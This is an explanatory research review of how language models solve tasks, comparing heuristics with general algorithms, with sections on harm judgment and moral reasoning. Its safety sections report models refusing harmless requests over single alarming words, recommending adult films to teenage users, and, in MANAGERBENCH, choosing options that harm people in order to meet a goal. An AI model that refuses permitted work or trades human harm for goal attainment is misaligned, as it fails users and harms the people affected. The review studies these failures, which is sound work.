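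In the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues (2024) found rules in the model that each concern a small part of the board. When a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule in the first two layers shifts the model's internal record of B4, C4 and D4 towards one player's colour. This rule sometimes applies when it shouldn't, and later layers then correct the record.

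Legal moves depend on 1,036 possible lines of pieces, between 15 and 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues searched for neurons that fire when one of a group of these lines is present. In layers 4 to 6, neurons dedicated to a single move covered 75.2% of the lines with an F1 score above 0.99, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons not dedicated to a single move raised the coverage to 90.6%.

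Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move they favour by only 1.5% on average and left other moves almost unchanged. This small, specific effect is consistent with many rules supporting each move. In the last layer, similar neurons instead lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because the network has to spread its predictions evenly over all of them. The report's best guess is that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics, but it does not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them.

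Othello-GPT's top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. A bag of heuristics can be this reliable because the board is finite. A few dozen neurons per square could in principle cover every line, and random games provide plenty of examples. The network also cannot be tested on a larger board, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. Lin and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may come from rare positions that the heuristics handle badly, but they had not yet checked this.

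Commenters on the report doubted that the network could have learned a neater procedure. The obvious one replays the game one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only 8 layers. It also can't feed the board it has computed after one move back into its early layers to compute the next. Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like many unrelated local tests if it ran all its checks in parallel.

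Local rules may thus be close to the best design for a network of this shape, and the Othello finding is weak evidence about tasks for which a compact procedure would fit. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such task. Researchers trained a small transformer to find paths through tree diagrams, and it learned to work backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree in each of its layers. When a path was too long for this, it also used a rule that looks one step ahead. A small network can therefore learn an algorithm, though here the number of layers limited how many levels it could climb.

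### A fact in two steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that Austin is the capital of Texas, or by using a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned from its training text.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step. They built a substitute for the model's MLPs out of 30 million *features*, artificial neurons that often respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. Features for Dallas influenced features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to influence features for Austin. Because the substitute is imperfect, the team then tested this account on the real model.

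When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

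A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that last answer. The second step must accept a state that the first step did not supply, so the model reuses the same step for different content. The swap also worked for places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that the step works better for some kinds of content than for others.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route, much like the parallel paths they traced when the model added numbers. Both routes lead to Austin on this prompt, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the model depends on. The example was also hand-picked from the cases where their method worked. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample.

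Work on other models suggests that they do use the two-step route, but that it often fails. According to Pan and colleagues, early layers tend to identify the linking fact (here, Texas) and later layers use it. Sometimes the first step finishes too late for the second. Researchers have repaired such failures by copying a later layer's state back into an earlier layer and rerunning the layers that follow. Llama-2 models often recall the linking fact but then fail to apply it.

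In one study in the survey, models formed an internal representation of the linking fact when they reasoned in two steps, but not on questions they could answer with a shortcut. When the researchers removed such shortcuts, performance fell by a factor of nearly three. A test made up of familiar pairs would therefore overstate how well a model combines facts.

### Looking up what the prompt says

In two-step recall, a model draws on facts stored in its weights. Researchers have found a more general mechanism in tasks where the facts are in the prompt.

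*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short stories with two characters. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and must answer "unknown" if that character could not know.

Prakash and colleagues proposed a procedure in advance and tested each part of it, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their account, the model gives each character, object and drink an internal tag that marks its place in the story, first or second. At the word "coffee", the model stores the tags of Carla and the cup beside the tag of the drink. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model recalls the same two tags, and attention heads find where they match and retrieve the tag "second drink". The model then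 uses that tag to look up the word "coffee". The team calls this pattern a *lookback*.

The most informative experiment used two stories. In the original, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. The altered story reversed the order of the characters and their containers and used new drinks, so its right answer, "tea", came first. The researchers copied the internal state at the final token from the altered story into the original. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", but copying it between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those earlier layers, the copied state must have represented "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading.

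In all 80 test cases, copying the state after layer 56 produced the other story's answer, and the effect in the middle layers was also consistent. A set of rules linking particular names to particular drinks would not be expected to produce "beer". Similar swaps revealed two further lookups. One matches characters and objects to drinks. The other operates when the story states that one character can see the other, and adds the second character's actions to what the first one knows.

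The mechanism carried over to new names, objects and drinks, to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and to stories from another dataset, BigToM. It is less clear how far it extends beyond these cases. With two characters, the tags only need to separate first from second. The stories in the main dataset also state who can see whom, so the model does not have to infer it from the scene. The team analysed only stories that the models answered correctly, and many smaller models could not do the task reliably. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 35% right when neither character could see the other and 9% when the story specified who could see whom, compared with 95% and 92% for the 70-billion-weight model.

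Solving a logic problem requires looking up values and then applying an operation to them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on one-step and two-step problems covering 11 logical rules. One example prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not" and the answer is True.

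When the team replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with averages, layer by layer, the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the final query in late layers. They also changed one fact so that the answer flipped, then copied states from the original prompt into the altered one. The states that restored the original answer were concentrated at the tokens that end each part of the prompt. Some attention heads attended from the expression or the query back to the words "True" and "False". In Qwen3-14B, removing 64 such heads reduced the right answer's probability lead over the wrong answer by 0.74, while removing 64 heads with no identified role did not reduce it.

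The stages appeared in the same order across rules, in one-step and two-step problems, and in all four models. They also remained when the expression came before the facts, but accuracy fell. In Qwen3-8B, it dropped from 87% to 74% even though the problems were logically identical, so an orderly mechanism can evidently still be brittle.

Chen and colleagues studied only prompts that a model answered correctly both before and after the change of fact. For Llama and Mistral, fewer than 41% of prompts met this condition. Random guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time, so some of these cases may be lucky guesses. The roles of the attention heads were also much less distinct in these two models. A larger gap is that the study shows when the MLPs matter but not what they calculate. Two truth values can combine in only four ways, so a handful of narrow rules could do the final logical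 step as well as a general procedure.

### Which tasks go with which mechanism

The general mechanisms in these studies mostly fetch information, while the heuristics mostly calculate something new from it. Fetching generalises easily because an attention head that finds a matching tag can retrieve any word stored there. Comparing two magnitudes in a single pass is harder, and rough cues are enough to compare most random pairs correctly. Arithmetic shows the same division, since a few attention heads copy the numbers and the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found are in the MLPs. A model can therefore use a general mechanism to find the relevant facts but still rely on brittle heuristics to weigh them.

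Local rules seem to work well when the possible cases are few enough to cover, as in Othello. A model also seems more likely to rely on them when a step-by-step procedure would need more layers than it has. Memorised shortcuts seem more common when the start and end of a chain of reasoning often appear together in ordinary text, as Dallas and Austin do. These patterns come from a handful of studies, and no experiment has varied one feature of the task while holding the others fixed.

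The choice of method also affects what researchers find. A scan of neurons will reveal a rule that a single neuron carries out, but Prakash and colleagues had to guess a whole procedure before they could test it. An algorithm spread over many layers is therefore easier to miss than a simple rule. Heuristics can be missed too, because the belief and logic studies discarded wrong answers, where competing heuristics would be easiest to see. Sasaki and colleagues kept wrong answers, and this difference may explain part of the contrast between cues and lookups.

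Model size also complicates the comparison. Othello-GPT is tiny, the quantity study stopped at 32 billion weights, and the clearest lookups come from models with 14 to 405 billion. If Prakash and colleagues had studied only Llama models with 8 billion weights, they would have had far fewer correct answers to analyse and might have found a different mechanism. But Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights show conflicting cues when they compare lengths in the quantity study and staged lookups when they evaluate a logical expression in the logic study, so at least some of the difference comes from the task or from how researchers examined it.

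## Whether models judge harm by surface cues

Judging harm involves several tasks. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot for a good film to watch. The model has to recognise that some films are unsuitable, relate this to the user's age, weigh it against giving an interesting answer, and leave out some titles as a result. Together, these tasks make up *safety-relevant reasoning*. A model could use a crude rule for one of them and still do the others well.

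The crude rule that researchers most often suspect models of using is to react to *harm cues*, whether or not the request is harmful. A harm cue is a word or phrase associated with a known category of harm, such as "overdose" or "explicit". Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by using examples that tend to be full of such words. A model that learned to react to the words would do about as well on those examples as one that learned what makes the requests harmful.

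### A teenager asks for a film

In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) tested whether models protect young users when a request contains no harm cue. They gave six models 118 requests, each with a note that the user is a teenager. In 43 of the requests, the wording or topic pointed to a known harm. One asked which e-cigarette to buy first, and another asked for dating apps to find sexual partners. The other 75 asked for film or television recommendations in ordinary terms.

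A language model then judged whether each answer was appropriate for someone aged 13 to 17. An answer counted as *misaligned* if, for example, it recommended anything rated R or TV-MA. Refusals counted as appropriate. Three different models judged a sample of the answers and agreed 85.3% of the time.

All six models gave misaligned answers more often to the requests without cues, by 14.7 to 80.0 percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap. It gave no misaligned answers to the requests with cues, but 80% of its film and television answers were misaligned. The smallest gap, for Gemini 3 Flash, was not statistically significant.

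However, the two groups of requests differ in more than their cues. A model can handle the e-cigarette question by refusing, but to answer the film question well, it has to list only suitable films. If a model names eight films and each has a 90% chance of being suitable, 57% of its lists will contain at least one that isn't. Patchy knowledge of age ratings could therefore produce a large gap between the two groups, even in a model that gives no special weight to alarming words.

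Misra and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled test. They replaced a harmless adjective with a harm cue in the 75 film and television requests, so that "a good movie" became "an explicit movie". The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model | Requests with harm cues | Film and TV requests | Same, with "explicit" | Same, with "naughty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 22.7 |
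| Gemma-12B | 11.6 | 85.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.7 | 58.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.5 | 94.7 | 74.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6 | 33.3 | 90.7 | 93.3 |

In five of the models, a single word cut the rate by 14.7 to 57.3 points. The drops for Claude Haiku 4.5 were not statistically significant. With "explicit", 23 of its answers improved and 12 got worse. A third word, "vulgar", produced a significant drop in only three models. In Gemini 3 Flash, all three words raised the rate, and with "vulgar" all its answers were misaligned.

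### What the added word changes

The simplest explanation for why models become safer when a teenager asks for explicit films is that the word "explicit" changes the request. A model should suggest suitable films when a teenager asks for a good one, but it shouldn't provide an explicit one. Misra and colleagues found that the cue words turned many of Gemma-12B's and Qwen3.5-4B's recommendations into refusals, some followed by safer suggestions. Refusals count as appropriate, so the misalignment rate can fall even if a model is no better at choosing films for teenagers. The researchers acknowledge that the added word may change the meaning of the request and therefore the right response. Gemini 3 Flash may simply have given users what they asked for.

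The models' refusals to recommend explicit films to a teenager are weak evidence that they follow a shallow rule, because a model that fully understood the request would also refuse. The high failure rate before the researchers added any cue is more revealing, since the models had been told the user's age.

Some of the published answers suggest that the models detected relevant information that their recommendations didn't reflect. Gemini 3 Flash included *Blue Eye Samurai* in a list of series that many teenagers enjoy, but added that it was "definitely more adult". Gemma-12B wrote that a teenager would probably want something with high energy, then suggested *Challengers*, a tennis drama with a mature rating. It used the user's age to guess their taste but not to decide what was suitable. In both cases, the error seems to lie in how the model related the content to the user or weighed it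 against the request. A handful of examples can't show how common this is.

Misra and colleagues looked for evidence inside the models by using activation patching on Gemma-12B and Qwen3.5-4B. They chose 51 pairs of requests in which the harmless adjective and the cue word take up the same number of tokens. At each layer, they copied the activations at the changed word from one version into the other, in both directions, and had the model finish its answer. Copying in the early layers shifted the misalignment rate, but the effect disappeared before the middle layers. They conclude that the models' child-safety behaviour is highly sensitive to word-level cues, which may trigger safety mechanisms regardless of the wider context.

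The location of the effect only weakly supports that conclusion, because any word that matters to the answer would probably show the same pattern. In the first layers, the vector at a word's position contains little besides the word itself, so replacing the vector is almost the same as editing the prompt. By the middle layers, attention heads have copied the relevant information to other positions, so a change at the original position comes too late to affect the answer. A model that based its answer on the whole request would show this pattern too. To find out how a model uses the word, researchers would have to patch the later positions as well, as Prakash and colleagues did at the final token of their stories about beliefs.

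The behavioural finding is better supported. Training a model to refuse familiar kinds of harmful request doesn't reliably make it careful when the harm would come from its own suggestions. The difference between requests with and without cue words persisted in Qwen3.5-4B when the researchers described the user in six other ways, from "a child" to "a sophomore in high school". However, none of the six models is its developer's strongest, and the controlled test covers only film and television.

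### Harmless requests with alarming words

Researchers can test whether a model responds to a request's meaning or only to its wording by putting an alarming word in a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that responds to the meaning will help, while one that reacts to "kill" may refuse. Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal*. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names XSTest and OR-Bench as benchmarks built from prompts that sound risky but are harmless in context.

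Some recent models still over-refuse often. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that accept audio, reports rates of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. When the researchers added a written description of the background, the average rate fell in every model they tested, so these models can make some use of written context. The benchmark consists of requests chosen because they seem harmful, so these rates are much higher than in everyday use. Text assistants may also behave differently from these audio models.

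*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) examines small open models that decline harmless requests because of a single word. The same sensitivity can make them less cautious about harmful requests. On harmful prompts from OR-Bench, replacing the word that most strongly provoked refusal made the models refuse less often, and so did adding a word that made them more willing to answer. The effects were modest. After the replacement, an automated judge's harmfulness score rose by at most 0.04. Some replacements may also have made the request milder. But adding a word that leaves the harmful request intact should not change whether a model refuses, so the effect of added words is better evidence of a surface rule than the effect of "explicit" on film requests.

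Safety training can cause over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trained small models on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also rejected over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. Earlier in training, the probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt reached about 10%.

The paper's explanation is that each training step that makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful prompt also makes it more likely to refuse other prompts. The effect is larger for prompts that the network treats more like the harmful one at that point in training. If the network represents "kill a process" much as it represents "kill a person", learning to refuse "kill a person" will make it more likely to refuse "kill a process" too.

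Ordinary phrases, as well as alarming words, may lead models to refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the parts of harmful training examples that directly expressed harmful intent, and called the remaining wording *refusal triggers*. In a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house, the trigger might be "a step-by-step guide to". The harmless requests that models refused were closer to these triggers in the models' internal states than the harmless requests they accepted. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model can learn to associate refusal with anything that often accompanies harm.

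Over-refusal is the clearest evidence that models rely on heuristics to recognise harm. Replacing or adding a single word can change whether a model refuses, and excessive caution alone wouldn't explain that unless the word also changes the risk. If a model understands that a request is harmless but refuses it just to be safe, the problem is how it weighs risks.

### Refusing without the ability to reason

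In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) looked for shallow refusal in models' internal workings. If models refuse because they reason about harm, damaging their ability to reason should also damage their refusals.

To find the parts of the model that matter for reasoning, one study trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head at the last token. One set distinguished harmful questions from ordinary factual ones, and another distinguished correct from incorrect answers to commonsense questions, which served as the test of reasoning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the harm classifiers were almost perfect from the earliest layers. The commonsense classifiers did no better than chance in the first 11 layers and reached an accuracy of only just over 60% in later ones.

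Hu and colleagues then disabled the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose outputs had given the best commonsense results. The commonsense classifiers fell to about chance level, while the harm classifiers remained nearly perfect. They also compared the answers of three Llama models before and after disabling the heads.

| Model | Commonsense accuracy | Safe responses to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
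| Llama-2-7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

Each commonsense question has five possible answers, so random guessing would get about 20% right. Llama-2-7B had lost most of its ability to answer these questions but still responded safely to almost every harmful question. Hu and colleagues conclude that these models refuse harmful requests without understanding why they are harmful.

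But recognising blatant harm may need very little reasoning. Most people would refuse to help with a murder without thinking it through. The harmful questions in this experiment came from collections of openly malicious requests, so vocabulary alone might be enough to separate them from ordinary factual questions. The result shows that the models can handle easy cases without the disabled heads, but not what they use when the harm depends on who is asking or what that person intends to do with the answer. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

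Testing the model on harmless requests would also show what the safety score means. A model that could no longer help anyone would score 100%, because a refusal or a string of nonsense contains nothing harmful. Hu and colleagues picked the heads to disable from layers where the commonsense classifiers barely beat guessing, so some may have ranked highly by luck. Disabling the same number of random heads would show whether the chosen ones are special to reasoning or whether the damage is more general.

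Hu and colleagues also found that strong reasoning doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus did well on reasoning benchmarks, but they did much worse on safety tests than the models the team had trained for safety. Differences in safety training could explain much of this gap. The Llama chat models in the damage experiment also predate the practice of training models to apply safety rules in written reasoning before they answer.

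Refusal can be fragile without being a bundle of heuristics. In a 2024 paper, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in some open models is fragile even though it depends on one compact internal feature.

### How the story is told

Many judgements about harm are also moral judgements, and some things that influence them are subtler than alarming words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers made small edits to the text, retold some stories from another point of view, and added brief attempts at persuasion. The models' verdicts were fairly stable under the small edits but changed much more when the point of view changed.

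This result is evidence against the simplest surface-cue account, because small changes in wording should have had more effect if particular words decided the verdict. But if the facts are the same whoever tells the story, a verdict that changes with the narrator still shows brittleness. The models may be responding to a broader pattern, such as who is speaking and who therefore seems to deserve sympathy.

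*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training a model to argue about moral questions more consistently made it more decisive. But on a test that presents conflicts from both sides, the model still often agreed with whoever was telling the story, and the rate fell only from 45.3% to 44.0% after training. It also accepted the user's framing of a situation more often, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.

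Negating a question can also change a model's moral judgment. A model should give opposite answers when asked whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake and whether the nurse should *not* report it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that a model can seem robust to paraphrasing, reordered instructions and reformatting while its moral stance still depends on whether the question is phrased positively or negatively. The usual robustness tests would miss this because they rarely compare the two phrasings.

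People's moral judgements also depend on context. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reviews psychological research in which these judgements shift with how an outcome is framed, the emotions it arouses and the relationships between those involved. Some of these differences may justify a different verdict. Many people think, for instance, that they owe more to a sibling than to a stranger. A changed verdict is a sign of brittleness only if the change in the story should not matter, and people disagree about which changes should matter.

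There is very little evidence from inside models on how framing affects their moral judgement. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is an exploratory study of one model's responses to 54 moral prompts. It used a tool that lists active neurons with machine-written descriptions of what each responds to. Only about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. Many others had descriptions that matched the setting of the story. For example, a dilemma about cannibalism on a stranded spaceship activated a group of neurons described as responding to cooking and food preparation.

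The prompts included 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which the model must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers varied either how the trolley could be diverted or who the people were. The model recommended intervening in 19 cases, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary may affect which concepts a model uses to reach its answer, but they present this only as a hypothesis. They kept one response per prompt. They also did not alter any neurons, so a small share of neurons with ethical descriptions could still determine the verdict.

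### Mature reasons and the choices they accompany

A model might give good reasons for a decision it reached in some other way. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 13 models, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those in the middle to social expectations and rules, and those at the highest to abstract principles. The models answered six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, and other language models assigned each answer to a stage.

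The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, mostly gave answers at these stages, and asking models to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Some models also combined high-stage justifications with choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

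They describe this inference as correlational, and there are good reasons for caution. Across all the models, justifications and choices were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Answers at the highest stages also resemble those that developers reward in training, so a high stage rating may reveal little about how a model reached its answer. Kohlberg classified the reasons people gave, not their choices, and someone at any stage could defend either stealing the drug or refusing to steal it. It is therefore hard to say what makes a choice "low-stage", and the evidence for the mismatch depends on that label.

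Hu and colleagues found a more direct mismatch between reasoning and answer in models they had trained to write out their reasoning about safety. In about 15% of the failures they analysed, either sound reasoning preceded an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning preceded a safe one.

Inconsistent reasons are not always a bad sign. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B work through moral questions in four steps. Another model identified the main ethical theory in each step, such as one based on duty, consequences or character. The main theory changed from one step to the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, and the models kept to one theory throughout about one time in six.

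This could mean that the models use whichever principle is most readily available. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, however, working step by step helped only when the models could combine theories. Their accuracy was 60.8% when they could, and 53.4% when they had to keep to one theory. Mixing theories may be part of good deliberation, but it may also make models easier to persuade. Huang and colleagues found that models were 1.29 times more susceptible to persuasion when their reasoning was unstable.

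### Recognising harm and choosing it anyway

The evidence on over-refusal suggests that models sometimes treat harmless requests as harmful. They can also recognise real harm and cause it anyway. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) asked models to act as managers with a goal to meet, such as raising a farm's crop yield. Each scenario offered a choice between an option that met the goal but harmed people and a harmless one that gave worse results. The scenarios added pressure, for instance by mentioning that competitors already used the harmful method. In a control set, the option that met the goal damaged only cheap, replaceable objects, so a sensible manager would choose it.

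The researchers also asked people and models to rate which option was more harmful to humans, from 1 (the goal-serving option is much more harmful) through 4 (no difference) to 7 (the other option is much more harmful). People's ratings averaged 2.14 for the scenarios with human harm. The table compares six models' ratings of these scenarios with their choices. The last column shows the results after the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters".

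| Model | Harm rating | Avoided harming people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk | Avoided harming people after the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 1.07 | 7% | 98% | 1% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 1.52 | 21% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.46 | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 1.83 | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.99 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

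All the models correctly identified the harmful option on average, but this did not predict their choices. Qwen-3-8B gave the goal-serving options higher harm ratings than any other model did, yet it almost always chose them. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest ratings and almost always avoided harm. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models fail because of their priorities, not because they cannot perceive harm.

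The effect of the added instruction supports this. The instruction changed how much the goal mattered but did not change the harm to people, and Gemini's rate of avoiding harm fell from 56% to 1%. In the voting model, the instruction added support for the harmful option without removing the support that harm gives to the safe one. Still, all the models avoided harm more often when the harmful option affected 15% of people than when it affected 5%, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

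These results do not rule out that models use heuristics to recognise harm. The scenarios describe the harm openly, so a model could identify the worse option from cue words alone. Asking directly about harm also draws the model's attention to something it may have neglected while pursuing the goal. The scenarios are synthetic and allow only two options, so a model cannot propose a better one. Simhi and colleagues ran the tests in August and September 2025, and developers have since released newer models.

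The control set suggests that some models may judge harm by a crude rule. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up its goal in most cases to protect objects of little value, and GPT-5 did so in more than half. A rule such as "avoid the option that causes damage" would explain this behaviour and their good record of avoiding harm to people. So could other things, such as a general preference for caution, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because it records only choices. It does show that a model can score well on avoiding harm to people without weighing how much is at stake.

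## Altered problems and adversarial inputs

A model can score well by using a crude rule that happens to fit the test questions. Researchers therefore change the questions, often mathematics problems, and check whether the model's answers stay correct. What they can learn from a wrong answer depends on how they chose the new questions.

### Three ways to change a question

*Natural variation* is the ordinary difference between one user's question and the next. If the training data contained many similar questions, a model could answer accurately using either a bag of heuristics or a general algorithm, so high accuracy doesn't show which it uses. As with the shift ciphers, accuracy should fall on rare questions if the model relies on heuristics, and on long questions if it runs an algorithm that sometimes makes mistakes.

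A *logic-preserving change* gives a problem new names, numbers or wording but keeps the steps of the solution. It should not affect a model that uses an algorithm, unless the new numbers make the steps harder. A model that uses a bag of heuristics should fail when the change reduces support for the right answer, or increases support for a wrong one, enough to put the wrong answer ahead. Most small changes won't do this, because other heuristics compensate. Such a model should therefore solve some versions of a problem and fail others, for no reason that a person working through the problem would recognise.

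*Adversarial inputs* are inputs found by searching for failures, so the failure rate on them means little by itself. If a model fails on 20 of the 1,000 possible versions of a problem, it will score near 98% on a random sample but can score 0% on a set found by a thorough search. Any imperfect system fails on some inputs, so what the failures have in common matters more than the failure rate. If the model relies on heuristics, its failures should share a pattern and persist under further small changes. If it runs an algorithm that makes random errors, the failures should be scattered and often disappear on a second attempt. An algorithm with a built-in limit, like the eight-bit adder, fails consistently beyond that limit.

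### New numbers in old problems

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. It has been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on its problems. GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024, turned 100 of them into templates. In one, a cook peels shrimps at a fixed rate and then sautés them in batches, and the task is to find the total time. A program fills in the name, the food and four numbers. With 90 shrimps, 6 peeled a minute, and batches of 30 that take 10 minutes each, the answer is 90/6 + 90/30 × 10 = 45 minutes.

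*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell et al., 2026) applied this method to seven open models. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the models wrote out their reasoning. On randomly chosen renumbered versions, accuracy was 9.7% lower than on the original problems for Llama-3.2-3B, but only 2.2% lower for the larger Qwen-2.5-72B.

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, altered arithmetic word problems without handmade templates. A language model turns each problem into a formula, generates new numbers and lists the edits to the text. Ordinary code then applies the edits and recomputes the answer. In one original problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The altered version changes 48 to 30 and half to a fifth, so the total becomes 36.

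Barker and colleagues started from problems that GPT-OSS-120B had solved and kept only the altered versions that passed automatic checks. That left 732 problems from GSM8K, 1,597 from MAWPS and 570 from MultiArith. The problems in MAWPS and MultiArith are shorter and more regular. The models could reason in writing but could not use tools. The researchers report that accuracy dropped by 12.2 to 25.8 percentage points on GSM8K and by at most 3.4 points on the other two.

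They measured these drops from 100% because GPT-OSS had answered all the originals correctly. The other two models had not, so the table compares each model's accuracy on the altered problems with its accuracy on the full set of originals (2,000 from GSM8K and 1,772 from MAWPS).

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, altered | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
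| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |

On this comparison, the GSM8K drops shrink to between 2 and 7 points, and all three models do better on the altered MAWPS problems than on the originals. The improvement on MAWPS more likely comes from selection than from the new numbers, since the altered set leaves out every problem that GPT-OSS failed or that the program could not rewrite. The same selection probably made the altered GSM8K set easier too, so the true drops there may lie between the two estimates. Running the 732 originals through all three models again would settle the question, and GPT-OSS should be included because it might not score 100% a second time.

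Barker and colleagues also warn that the scoring may have marked some answers wrong because the output was cut off or hard to parse. Any remaining drop could come from heuristics that suit particular numbers, but it could also come from the model remembering some of the original answers.

### Addition with unfamiliar digits

Renumbering a problem leaves its digits familiar. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols. They built 100,000 addition problems, each with two whole numbers of up to 20 digits, and rewrote some of them in invented notations, such as one where u stands for 0, d for 1 and a for 2. The prompt gave the sum of every pair of symbols, showed two worked examples, and told the model to write out the addition column by column. Following this procedure does not require knowing which number each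 symbol stands for.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on addition fell from 99.8% with ordinary digits to 7.5% with symbols, GPT-4o's from 93.4% to 9.6%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 98.9% to 16.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 99.2% to 56.0%. The paper's abstract gives symbolic accuracy as 7.5% or less, but several models in its results scored higher. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models add by matching patterns and have not learned the rule.

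One set of their results could also be explained by Qwen2.5-7B following the column procedure but getting each column right only 75% of the time. Its accuracy on n-digit numbers would then be about 0.75ⁿ. The last column of the table gives this value for the middle of each range.

| Digits in each number | Accuracy with symbols | Predicted by 0.75ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| 4–6 | 24.3% | 23.7% |
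| 7–9 | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

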